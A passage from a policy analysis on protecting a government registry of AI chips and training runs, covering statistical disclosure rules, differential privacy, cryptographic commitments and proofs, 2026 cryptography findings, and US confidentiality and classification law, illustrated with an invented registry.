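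If the registry recorded chip counts in two bands, one up to 50,000 and one from 50,000 to 100,000, Quarry Road would fall into the upper band. Outsiders can already estimate from satellite images that it has between 57,000 and 112,000 chips, so a thief would learn almost nothing new about it. Although bands conceal individual sites, a rival state could still use the stolen data to estimate national capacity. If chip counts are spread evenly within each band, assuming that every site is at the middle of its band will usually give a total within 3 per cent of the true 5 million, because the errors largely cancel.

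Recording chip counts in bands makes enforcement harder. As many as 30,000 chips could disappear from Quarry Road without moving the site into a different band. The custodian would also have to make the figures for power, peak speed and the planned run less precise, because the chip count can be worked out from any of them.

### Places, dates and deletion

Recording a site's region instead of its address protects small and disguised sites but does little to protect well-known ones. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes whether to include hardware location as one of the hardest decisions about what a registry should contain. If the registry omits the address, the regulator must ask the operator for it before a visit, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. The regulator could avoid this by getting the address from the electricity company.

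Delayed reporting works best for training plans. If Operator A only had to report its run after it ended, the report would arrive in July, six weeks after the run finished. A thief could no longer use the registry to time an attack on the run or prepare to steal the completed weights. But the government would lose the chance to question the developer beforehand. That loss is serious if the law lets officials stop or delay a run, but small if they can only collect information about it. As a compromise, a developer could report a run when it starts but leave out its size and expected end. A thief who saw the report would then know that a run was under way, but not when the weights would be complete.

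Delay gives much less protection to facts that change slowly. When the EIA proposed in 2002 to relax its protection of statistical tables once the data were three years old, it received 19 sets of comments, nine in favour and nine against. According to the Federal Register (2003), some opponents objected that their fuel prices and operating costs changed little from year to year. The EIA then narrowed the policy to kinds of data that it no longer collected in confidence. The same objection would apply to an address, which is as useful to an attacker after three years as on the first day.

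Deleting old reports on a schedule limits how much history a thief can take at once. A registry that receives 100 rows each quarter would hold 4,000 after ten years if nobody deleted any, but only 100 if the custodian kept just the latest quarter. The custodian has to delete old backups too. Deletion does little against an intruder who stays for a year and copies each report as it arrives.

Old registry entries are also evidence against operators that sell chips illegally. Courts need the chip counts but not the training plans, which are the most sensitive field. The custodian could therefore delete each training plan when the run ends and keep chip counts for as long as prosecutors can bring charges for illegal exports.

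### Security descriptions and operators' names

The regulator would lose little if the registry left out descriptions of security measures, because an inspector can read a site's security plan on the premises and leave without a copy. The government could no longer use the registry to compare the defences of all 15 operators, for example to find everyone who uses a contractor that has just had a breach, but it could telephone the operators and ask.

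Replacing the descriptions with a simple pass or fail creates a new problem, because a list of failures would show an attacker which sites to try first. It would be better to record only the date of the last inspection and keep the result with the inspectors until the operator has fixed any faults.

The custodian could also identify each site in the main file by a random number and have another office hold the key linking numbers to operators. A thief with only the main file would not know which company to approach or impersonate. Each site would need its own number, because if all of an operator's sites shared one, a thief who found three numbers with a million chips each could guess which companies they belonged to. But the regulator would then need the key to add up an operator's chips. It would have to consult the key regularly to catch a training run divided among small sites, and each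 consultation would bring the two files together.

### Why 15 operators are hard to hide

Anonymisation usually works by making each person indistinguishable from others. A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 other rows. For k = 5, the custodian would make the details less precise until every combination, such as a region and a size band, applied to at least five sites. Five regions and two size bands give ten combinations, so the 100 sites would average ten per combination.

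Grouping sites protects less than it seems to. If all five large sites in one region belong to Operator A, a thief learns who owns them without having to tell them apart. A thief can also use outside measurements to single out one row. Grouping operators works even worse. Fifteen operators can form at most three groups of five, and the group with the three largest must also include two with perhaps 167,000 chips each. The regulator would learn very little from that group's size band, which would run from 167,000 to 1 million chips.

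Statistical offices have the same difficulty when a few companies dominate an industry. Under an (n, k) dominance rule, an office withholds a figure if the n largest contributors account for more than k per cent of it. (This k is unrelated to k-anonymity.) Kinyon (2024), a statistician at the EIA, explains in *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews* that the agency mainly uses a different test, the P% rule. Under this rule, it withholds a figure if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's contribution too closely.

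Suppose that a custodian wants to publish the number of chips in the invented country's eastern region:

| Contributor | Chips |
|---|---|
| Operator A | 120,000 |
| Operator B | 70,000 |
| Operator C | 10,000 |
| Published total | 200,000 |

Suppose a registry's total is 200,000 chips, of which Operator A has 120,000 and Operator B has 70,000. If the custodian published the total, Operator B could subtract its own chips and conclude that Operator A has at most 130,000, which is only 8 per cent too high. Under the P% rule, the custodian must withhold the total if the chips held by everyone except the two largest operators number less than P per cent of the largest operator's chips. The US Energy Information Administration keeps its value of P secret, but if P were 10, the threshold would be 12,000. The other operators have only 10,000 chips, so the custodian would have to withhold the total.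 A (2, 85) dominance rule, under which a total is withheld if the two largest contributors account for more than 85 per cent of it, gives the same result because A and B have 95 per cent of the chips.

Withholding one figure is seldom enough. If the custodian published the national total and the other four regional figures, anyone could find the eastern figure by subtraction. The custodian would have to withhold a second region's figure, then check that the sum of the two, which readers could still calculate, did not reveal too much. The public would lose two of five regional figures because one company is large. Kinyon notes that finding the right combination of figures to withhold is generally difficult, and that one of the EIA's programs sometimes withholds too little or too much in complicated tables.

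The EIA has sometimes kept information confidential that outsiders could find themselves. In December 2002 the protected items for power plants included fuel stocks, some costs, and latitude and longitude, according to the 2003 notice. The coordinates were protected even though anyone could see the plants from a road, while the amount of electricity each plant generated and the fuel it burned were public.

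These methods protect published tables but don't change the stored records, so a compute registry that published only safe statistics could still lose all its records in one theft. A thief inside the EIA's network would find the figures that the P% rule had removed from publication. Such a system may also involve hundreds of people. EIA's *2018 cipsea report* counted 574 people under its rules for confidential data, only 128 of them federal employees.

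### Differential privacy

All the rules above depend on guesses about what a reader already knows. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any published figure can reveal, whatever else the reader knows. The custodian adds random noise to each figure before publishing it.

A method of publishing figures from the registry is differentially private if adding or removing any one site changes the probability of each possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. The custodian chooses ε (epsilon), and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 1, an observer who thought there was an even chance that a certain site existed could become at most 73 per cent sure of it after reading the published figure.

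The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the largest difference one site could make, divided by ε. No site in the invented registry has more than 100,000 chips, so at ε = 1 the scale is 100,000. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 times the scale, or about 141,000 chips.

| What the noise hides | Published figure | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the figure |
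|---|---|---|---|
| A site with 100,000 chips | National total of 5 million | 141,000 | 3% |
| A site with 100,000 chips | Regional total of 200,000 | 141,000 | 71% |
| An operator with 1 million chips | National total of 5 million | 1.41 million | 28% |

Enough noise to hide single sites would leave the national figure usable but not the regional one, because about 7 per cent of the time it would give the eastern region a negative number of chips. Hiding a whole operator requires ten times as much noise, because removing one of the three largest would change the total by a million. Nineteen times out of 20, the published national total would then fall between 2 million and 8 million, and a rival could probably make a better estimate from customs records.

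In a population census, by contrast, adding or removing one person changes a count by one, and the noise for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. The method works well when each contributor makes up a tiny share of the total, but in a compute registry one contributor can account for a fifth of it.

Repeated publication weakens privacy because each release reveals a little more. Four quarterly totals at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 4, and e^4 is about 55. To keep the year's combined ε at 1, the custodian would have to use ε = 0.25 each quarter, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 566,000 chips, or 11 per cent of the national total. Noise that large would hide a build-up of 60,000 chips.

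Noise can protect the stored records too, but only if the operators add it before they report, so that the custodian never holds a true chip count. However, if each of 100 sites added the same amount of noise, the error in the national total would have a standard deviation of about 1.41 million, ten times the figure if the custodian added noise once.

Statistical agencies have had similar problems with simpler kinds of noise. Kinyon reports that the Census Bureau decided to multiply companies' figures by random factors, instead of withholding table cells, in the 2026 survey of manufacturers' energy use. He warns that noise can hide real changes between surveys and is hard to balance when a few firms are much larger than the rest.

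### General reports and enforcement

Inspectors can't enforce a rule with vague records, which is the obvious objection to the "highly generalized" reports Villasenor calls for in the Brookings article. For example, a total of 200,000 chips in the eastern region doesn't show whose chips are missing, and prosecutors can't prosecute a company on the basis of a size band. Similarly, staff at the FTC, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, warned that keeping energy statistics on individual plants confidential could harm regulation and law enforcement. They suggested giving selected state and federal agencies access.

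Even detailed records may be useless for enforcement if the law under which the government collects them limits their use to statistics. Kinyon explains that a 2018 confidentiality law places this limit on ten EIA surveys, and Voltgrid News reports that the same law would cover the agency's data centre survey. The EIA could therefore hold figures for about 1,400 sites but be unable to give any of them to export inspectors for use against a smuggler. A government that wants to use a registry for enforcement has to say so in the law, and operators will then know that their answers can be used against them.

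The general reports Villasenor recommends are enough for emergency planning and nearly enough for noticing large runs, but not enough to catch a smuggler or satisfy a suspicious treaty partner. Most of the details needed for enforcement are not the ones an attacker wants most. A chip's serial number is little help to someone planning to sabotage a building or steal a model. Such a person would find security measures and the dates of future runs very useful, but none of the four uses strictly requires collecting them.

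A government could therefore keep two small files. One would contain chip identifiers, owners and regions for export inspectors. The other would describe sites, and its row for Quarry Road might look like this:

| Field | Full row | Reduced row |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator A | A random number, with the key at another office |
| Address | 4100 Quarry Road, Building 2 | Northern region |
| Chips | 80,000 of Model X | 50,000 to 100,000 |
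| Peak speed and power | 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second; 160 megawatts | Left out |
| Planned runs | One run of 5 × 10^26 operations from 1 March | Left out; Operator A reports the run separately once it starts |
| Security measures | Two-person rule, network design, contractor's name | Left out |

The chip file would still be worth stealing, because anyone who counted the identifiers under each owner would learn exactly how many chips every operator has, which a rival state would like to know. Inspectors should also keep their notes on missing chips out of the file, since smugglers would want those most.

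In 2024, BIS proposed nearly the opposite. It would have collected training plans and security measures but no chip identifiers, so the data would have been more useful to a spy than to an export inspector.

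## Cryptographic methods for answering questions without pooling records

A custodian that replaces one detailed registry with two reduced files must still protect both. Cryptographic methods instead let operators keep their own records and give the government only the answer to a question, such as how many chips a region has or whether a seized chip came from a particular seller. Most of the ideas date from the 1980s, and some have worked well in practice. However, each method leaks some information, and none checks whether an operator's records are accurate.

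### Sealing a record

A commitment lets an operator fix the content of a record now and reveal it later. Operator A takes its row for Quarry Road, adds a long random number and runs both through a hash function to get a short string. It sends the string to the custodian and keeps the row and the random number. When an inspector asks about Quarry Road, Operator A hands over the row and the number. The inspector runs them through the same function and checks that the result matches the string on file. Operator A cannot have changed its chip count from 80,000 to 78,000 in the meantime, because finding a different row that gives the same string would take more computing power than anyone has.

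A thief who stole the custodian's file before then would get 100 meaningless strings, about 3 kilobytes in all, and would learn that each operator had declared something and when.

Without the random number, a thief could guess the sealed values. If an operator hashed each ten-digit serial number alone, the thief could hash all 10^10 possible serials and look for matches among the stolen strings. At 10^9 guesses per second, which a single graphics card can reach, that would take ten seconds. Chip counts would be even easier to guess, because no site in the invented registry has more than 100,000 chips. A secret 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all on one serial would take about 10^22 years at the same speed. Each entry needs its own random number. If Operator A used the same one throughout, opening a single entry would reveal it and allow the inspector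 to guess all the others.

Commitments are useful even where the government holds the plain records. If a fire destroyed those records, an operator that had secretly sold some chips could not lie about its earlier count, because the false number would not match its old seal, which could be kept at a court, for example. A developer could also seal its training plans in January and open them in June to prove it had declared the run in time, without exposing the dates to thieves. As with delayed reporting, officials could not question the developer beforehand.

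### The escrow for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applies commitments to a problem much like Villasenor's. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks. North Korea had reason to refuse, because if the talks failed, it would already have handed over "a target list that could enable a preventive military attack".

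The scheme lays a grid over the map, with points about a mile apart, which gives 151,200 locations. North Korea would seal an entry for every location, including the empty ones, so that the number of seals would not reveal the number of sites (probably 100 to 200). It would then hash the seals in pairs, and keep hashing the results in pairs until one string was left. Its diplomats would hand over only that string, which would fit on a slip of paper.

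To disclose one location, North Korea would reveal its entry and 18 hashes, one for each level of pairing. The Americans could use these to recalculate the final string and confirm that the entry had been part of the declaration from the start, without learning anything about any other location. An entry could also contain a second seal. Opening the entry for a weapons store might reveal its position and type, but leave the number of warheads under a seal that North Korea could open just before an inspection. Each seal would include a random number chosen by the inspectors, to prove that North Korea made the seal after receiving that number.

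The scheme also gives North Korea a reason to declare all its sites. If American intelligence noticed something suspicious, the United States would name the coordinates and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared a site there. Inspectors would wait for the planned visit if it had, and make a special one if it had not. But this checks only the places the Americans already suspect, and North Korea learns from each question what they have spotted.

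States could exchange sealed lists of data centres in the same way, but the seals would protect less because satellites can already find most large data centres. The main benefit would be to hide small sites and chip counts until an inspection.

UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a version that needs no treaty partner. A state that had promised to limit its missiles would seal a declaration about its silos, use a public random number generator to pick some of them, and show, in view of satellites, that these were empty. Because the draw is public, the state could not steer it towards convenient silos. A government could use the same method to choose which of its 100 registered sites to inspect.

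### Adding up chip counts nobody reveals

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. The simplest case is addition. In the earlier example of the eastern region, Operators A, B and C have 120,000, 70,000 and 10,000 chips, and the government might want only the total.

Each operator splits its chip count, in thousands, into three shares. It picks two shares at random between 0 and 999 and chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal its chip count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two operators.

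| | Chips (thousands) | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 120 | 412 | 655 | 53 |
| Operator B | 70 | 238 | 901 | 931 |
| Operator C | 10 | 774 | 86 | 150 |
| Last three digits of the sum | 200 | 424 | 642 | 134 |

Each operator adds up the shares it holds and announces the last three digits of the sum. The announced numbers are 424, 642 and 134, which add up to 1,200. The last three digits give the right total of 200, or 200,000 chips. Operator B has seen only one of Operator A's shares, 655, which is equally likely whatever A's count is.

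Calculating the total in secret does not make it safer to announce. Operator B can subtract its own chips from the total to put a ceiling on A's count, and if B and C share their counts, they can work out A's exactly. With so few operators, adding enough random noise to prevent this would obscure the total itself.

The best-known deployment is the Boston Women's Workforce Council's study of the gap between men's and women's earnings. Employers did not want to hand over their payrolls, so computer scientists at Boston University built a web page that split each employer's figures into two random-looking parts. The university received one part, and only the council could decrypt the other. Neither could read any employer's figures alone, but each added up its parts, and they combined the two sets of sums to get the totals. In 2016, dozens of employers with more than 100,000 workers between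 them took part.

The Boston employers had volunteered and had little to gain by lying. An operator with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to enter a false number, and nobody else would see that number. Even an honest mistake, such as entering 12,000 instead of 120,000, would be hard to notice. The rules could require operators to seal their counts first and prove that they used the sealed numbers in the calculation. An inspector could later open a sealed count and compare it with the chips in the building.

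### Matching seized chips with sales lists

Suppose customs officers have seized 500 smuggled chips and want to know whether a certain company sold them. If they send the company a list of the chips, a corrupt employee could warn the smugglers. The company, meanwhile, does not want to give the government a list of everything it has sold. Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common without either side showing its list to the other.

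In one common method, each side has a secret exponent. Both sides first use a public rule to convert every serial number into another number. Suppose one seized chip's serial number becomes 4, the customs office's secret exponent is 3, and the company's is 5. Both sides keep only the remainders after dividing by 23.

- The customs office calculates 4³ and sends the company the remainder, 18. The company raises this to the power 5 and returns the remainder, 3.
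- The company also raises every number on its own list to the power 5. If it sold the chip, its list contains a 4, which becomes 12. It sends the 12 to the customs office, which raises it to the power 3 and again gets 3.

The order of the two powers does not matter, so a chip on both lists ends up as the same number. A chip that starts as 9 becomes 6 and does not match. Real systems use far larger numbers, or points on a curve, so that nobody can work out the secret powers from the messages.

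The customs office learns which of its 500 chips the company sold and how long the company's sales list is. The company learns only that the office asked about 500 chips. The office cannot test all ten billion serials by itself, as it could with plain hashes, because the company has to raise every guess to its secret power. The office could still cheat by submitting serials from chips it never seized, so the company should limit how many serials it accepts.

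A match identifies the seller but not the buyer. Some versions attach a label, such as the buyer's name, to each entry and reveal the label only for matches.

### Proving that a total is under a limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a treaty allows at most 100,000 chips per site, and Operator A wants to show that Quarry Road complies without disclosing that the site has 80,000.

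Counting in thousands of chips, the site is 20 below the limit of 100. Operator A seals its count, 80, and each of the seven binary digits of 20, which are 0010100. Without opening any seal, it proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that the number they represent plus the sealed count equals 100. An operator with 105,000 chips at a site could not produce this proof, because the difference would be −5, which seven binary digits cannot represent. The method requires commitments that can be added together while sealed.

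Operator A proves each claim by answering random challenges. In a simple version, an operator whose claim is false has a one in two chance of answering each challenge correctly, and about a one in a trillion chance of answering 40 in a row correctly. Newer proofs, called zkSNARKs, replace the exchange with one short message that anybody can check.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses such proofs to track warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles it. With each new entry, the owner proves that the change obeys the treaty, for instance that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden place, without revealing where it is. Because each link depends on the one before, the owner cannot rewrite an old entry. A registry could give each AI chip a similar passport and require a proof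 that every resale went to a permitted country.

Each proof reveals that a statement is true, and many such statements together can reveal a secret. An official who could ask Operator A whether Quarry Road had more than 50,000 chips, then more than 75,000, and so on would need only 17 answers to find the exact number. The law would have to fix the questions in advance or limit how many officials could ask.

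### Enclaves and searchable encryption

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. All 15 operators could encrypt their full rows so that only the enclave could decrypt them. A program they had agreed on might then add up each operator's chips and output the names of those able to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running, which the operators can check before they send any data. An enclave can run almost any program at nearly normal speed, whereas multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs make complicated calculations enormously slower.

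The weakness of enclaves is that everyone has to trust the hardware. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves by timing their operations, exploiting work that processors begin before checking permissions, and attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. An attacker who obtains the signing key can make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, so operators would send it their records.

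*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the enclaves on existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Aarne and Petrie explain that chip companies rush new products to market at the expense of security testing, and that most buyers cannot judge how secure the products are. Rival states may also suspect that each other's designs contain back doors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed.

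Searchable encryption lets a custodian search encrypted rows without decrypting them. An official with the key turns "northern region" into a coded search term, and the server returns the matching rows. Someone watching the server can't read the search words but can see which rows match and how often a search is repeated. Researchers have combined such patterns with outside knowledge to work out the content of searches and records. In the invented registry, an intruder who knew from satellite images that the north had 12 sites could guess that a search returning 12 rows was for the northern region and that those rows described northern sites.

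A compute registry hardly needs this method, which suits databases too large to download. An official can copy all 100 encrypted rows to an offline computer, decrypt them there and search them in private.

### What the methods leave unsolved

No calculation on declared records can show that the declaration is complete. Even if Operator A owns a hidden cluster, its seals will open correctly, its totals will add up, and it can prove that every declared site is under the limit. Perry accepts that any such system relies on accurate data from somewhere else, but argues that the American and Russian warhead databases are trustworthy because a false entry could lead to a lost weapon and the other side's satellites might expose it. That argument is weaker for AI chips, because losing track of 2,000 of them would be an accounting problem for a company rather than a national emergency, and satellites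 would not detect the loss. Evidence that the declaration is complete would still have to come from factory records, sales lists and physical counts.

Thieves would also go after the keys. Operator A has to store the random numbers that open its seals, probably near the original records, and a thief who took those records would not need the numbers. If Operator A lost the numbers, it could no longer open its seals. A dishonest operator could pretend that this had happened, so the law would have to treat failure to open a seal as a violation. If the custodian holds a key to the whole registry, it could split the key among several bodies by secret sharing. Otherwise an intruder might find the key in a readable file, as the testers at BIS found passwords.

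Investigators sometimes need raw records even when cryptographic methods are available. An inspector needs a site's address to visit it, and a prosecutor must show a court who bought the chips. These cases involve a few rows at a time, which operators can reveal individually. Browsing is harder to replace. An analyst reading through the rows might notice that three apparently unrelated operators share a director, or that one site's power figure does not fit its chip count. A cryptographic query can find such patterns only if someone thinks to check for them, and smugglers will evade the checks they know about.

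These methods would work best for routine checks on operators that are mostly honest, where a yes or a total is enough.

### How near the proposals are to use

The simplest tools are already available. Any operator could seal its records today with free software, and UNIDIR's scheme relies on open-source tools and existing satellites. Perry's warhead system is still a prototype, but its code is public and its developers demonstrated it to the State Department in 2023. It combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so each country can trust the seals even if it distrusts the other's standard.

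Proofs about what AI chips have been doing are much further off. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and found cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. Such a proof would show that a developer had trained a model as it declared, without revealing the data or the weights. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that most of the approaches it covers need years of research, though physical inspections can often substitute for them.

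One proposal in that report, "compute accounting", would combine a log of each chip's work with spot checks. A data centre's operator would declare what its chips had done, and a verifier would repeat a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trusted. The operator would then argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a secret training run. Quarry Road's 80,000 chips provide about 173 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 35 million, so Operator A would have to account for at least 80 per cent of its chips' time to rule out such a run. The trusted facility is the hardest part to arrange, because the verifier would be running another country's secret code there, and nobody has yet built one that rival states would accept.

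### The weaknesses found in 2026

All these methods depend on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve, and in 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in some of them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic that July, describes two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

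More serious findings followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which American officials chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies are nonetheless moving their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

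They did not say which cryptography is weak. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting America's most sensitive systems, had urged the operators of those systems to speed up the same move. The NSA told organisations to look for most elliptic curves, except two larger ones, and for a related technique called pairings, but not for RSA, an older system. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads these details as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most web connections, "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already recommended RSA and one of the larger curves. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes RSA's omission as a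 hint that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers.

A separate Anthropic result has caused some confusion. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the result weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, though not enough for a practical attack. According to SMBlog, using it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. Anthropic and OpenAI say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government.

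If Valsorda is right, the damage would vary from method to method:

| Method | What it often relies on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-based commitments | Hash functions, which are not on the NSA's list | Nothing, as far as anyone has said |
| Adding up shares | Ordinary encryption between the operators | Someone who had recorded the messages could recover every count |
| Matching lists | Elliptic curves or a similar problem | The customs office could work out the company's secret power from one match, then test all ten billion serials |
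| Short zero-knowledge proofs | Pairings | An operator could forge a proof, though its real count would usually stay hidden |
| Enclaves | Elliptic-curve signatures | An ordinary computer could pass as an enclave |

The second and third rows are the worrying ones for privacy, because a fix would come too late for messages already copied. A custodian can re-encrypt its own copy with a stronger method, but not a stolen one. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

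A compute registry is less exposed to this danger than most secrets the NSA protects, some of which, SMBlog notes, must stay secret for 75 years or more. A thief who copied the encrypted registry in 2026 and broke the encryption in 2031 would find little that was still accurate except the addresses, and satellites would probably have revealed most of those by then. With only 15 operators, the custodian could also avoid the suspect mathematics of elliptic curves by encrypting the file with AES and handing over the keys in person.

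### Replacing an algorithm

According to Otto, the NSA's advice stresses that the ability to replace an algorithm matters as much as the algorithm's strength. Hurst likewise wants organisations to be able to change algorithms again without an outage. This is easy for the stored registry, because the custodian would label each row with the method that protects it and could re-encrypt all 100 rows in seconds.

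Old commitments need more care, because the operator must not be able to change the content while resealing it. Hash functions tend to fail gradually, which leaves time to act. For the older standard SHA-1, researchers expected for years that someone would find two documents with the same hash before anyone did. Philippe and colleagues propose combining several hash functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them remains secure, and resealing the declaration if doubts arise. Operator A could put its original row and random number under a new seal while the old function was still sound. When it later opened the entry, the row would have to match both seals.

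The hardest algorithms to replace are those built into chips. One design that Ansari describes would spread thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip. Each block would have its own circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures and a key in memory that nobody can rewrite. If someone broke elliptic-curve signatures, the owner would have to replace the chip. A separate security processor that runs ordinary software could be updated instead, but it would have to check the update's signature with an algorithm that was still secure.

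## Classifying, restricting or sharing the registry

The law has to settle who may read the registry and what happens to anyone who leaks it, however well the custodian encrypts the data. Protections for an American registry could range from the weakest, a promise not to publish what companies report, to the strongest, classification, which would let only a few vetted people read the registry on a separate network.

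### Protection short of classification

BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register relied on business confidentiality, placing every submission under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) forbids disclosing information that the president deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Anyone who wilfully discloses it faces up to a $10,000 fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The president can lift the protection by finding that secrecy would harm the national defence. The section doesn't specify how agencies must store the information.

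The protection also depends on a temporary law. As of 5 December 2026, most of the Act, including section 705, is due to expire on 11 December. A clause in a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record, moved the expiry date there from 30 September. The funding law took effect in early September, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031, but the bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

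If the Act lapsed, section 705 would still let the government demand information for two more years, but it doesn't clearly extend the confidentiality rule. Prosecutors could still charge an official who had leaked a company's answers before the Act lapsed, but a defence lawyer could argue that leaking them afterwards was no crime. This gap matters to the companies that answered BIS's survey in January 2024, and a permanent registry would need a confidentiality rule with no expiry date.

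The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, so the registry would also need an exemption. One existing exemption covers confidential commercial information, which should include most chip counts and training plans. Another covers records that a different statute requires agencies to withhold, and Congress could write that requirement into a registry law. An exemption would keep journalists and competitors from getting the registry through a records request, but it would not prevent theft.

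Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the government's label for unclassified records that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) set common rules for CUI, which also apply to outside organisations that handle it. An archived list of categories, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, defines "proprietary business information" broadly enough to cover trade secrets, research and future products, so operators' reports would fit there. Another category, protected critical infrastructure information, is less suitable than its name suggests because it is meant for information that companies volunteer.

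| Protection | Who may see the records | Usual penalty for a deliberate leak | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Officials, with no further test in the section | A year in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both | The agency decides |
| Information-request exemption | Does not regulate officials' access | None of its own | No rule |
| CUI | People with a lawful government purpose | Depends on the law behind the label | A system that meets a moderate federal security standard |
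| Classification | Vetted people who have signed a secrecy agreement and need the information | Up to ten years in prison, and more for passing it to a foreign government | An approved network or a safe |

BIS could combine these protections for the same file by labeling it CUI, promising confidentiality under section 705 and refusing information requests. But as the inspector general's test showed, the CUI label would add little protection unless BIS enforced the rules that come with it.

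### Classifying a list of unclassified facts

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An authorized official must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include economic matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. "Damage" justifies the lowest level, Confidential, "serious damage" justifies Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" justifies Top Secret.

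Section 1.7(e), the order's rule on aggregation, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets these conditions and that no single item reveals. Even if all 100 addresses in the invented registry were public, a list showing that three rival operators depend on the same maintenance contractor would reveal a relationship that no single row does, and an official could easily describe the damage. Whether the list's completeness would count is less certain. A spy would value knowing that there are exactly 100 sites, but that fact is arguably neither an association nor a relationship.

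Officials must normally mark which portions of a document are classified, so a registry classified Secret as a whole could consist of rows that are each unclassified. An inspector could then carry the Quarry Road row on a visit to that site. Several rows together might still be classified, depending on which ones they are. Ten rows chosen at random would reveal little, but the rows for the ten largest sites would reveal the ranking that the classification was meant to protect. The order sets no minimum number of rows for a compilation, so the custodian's own guide would have to explain which extracts count as one.

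The condition about government ownership or control limits what officials can do with companies' information. Operator A owns its internal planning file, and the government does not control it. A report that the law requires Operator A to submit is arguably produced for the government, which also controls its own copy. Officials could therefore classify that copy but could not use the order to stop Operator A from announcing the start of its training run. This might change if the registry came with licences for large clusters, as in the "pause button" proposal. Under Obama's order, a licensee that produces information it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

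Congress has given officials more control over private information in a few fields. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon designs as secret no matter who produces them, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application. A milder rule, like the one for American nuclear power plants, might suit AI companies better. Plant owners must protect unclassified details of their security, which the National Archives lists as "Safeguards Information", and may show them only to people who have passed a background check and need to know them. A similar law could protect an operator's security plan without the government taking a copy.

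The order also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or hide a mistake, and they must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Protecting Operator A from its competitors would therefore not be a sufficient reason. Each decision to classify must set a date or event on which the secrecy ends, normally within ten years and at most 25 for information of this kind. For a planned training run, the end of the run would be a natural choice.

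### What classification adds and what it costs

A classified network has no internet connection, so it would have blocked the routes intruders used to breach OPM and read Commerce's email. But the custodian does not have to classify the registry to disconnect it. The custodian could keep a file of 100 rows on an isolated computer under any of the four protections.

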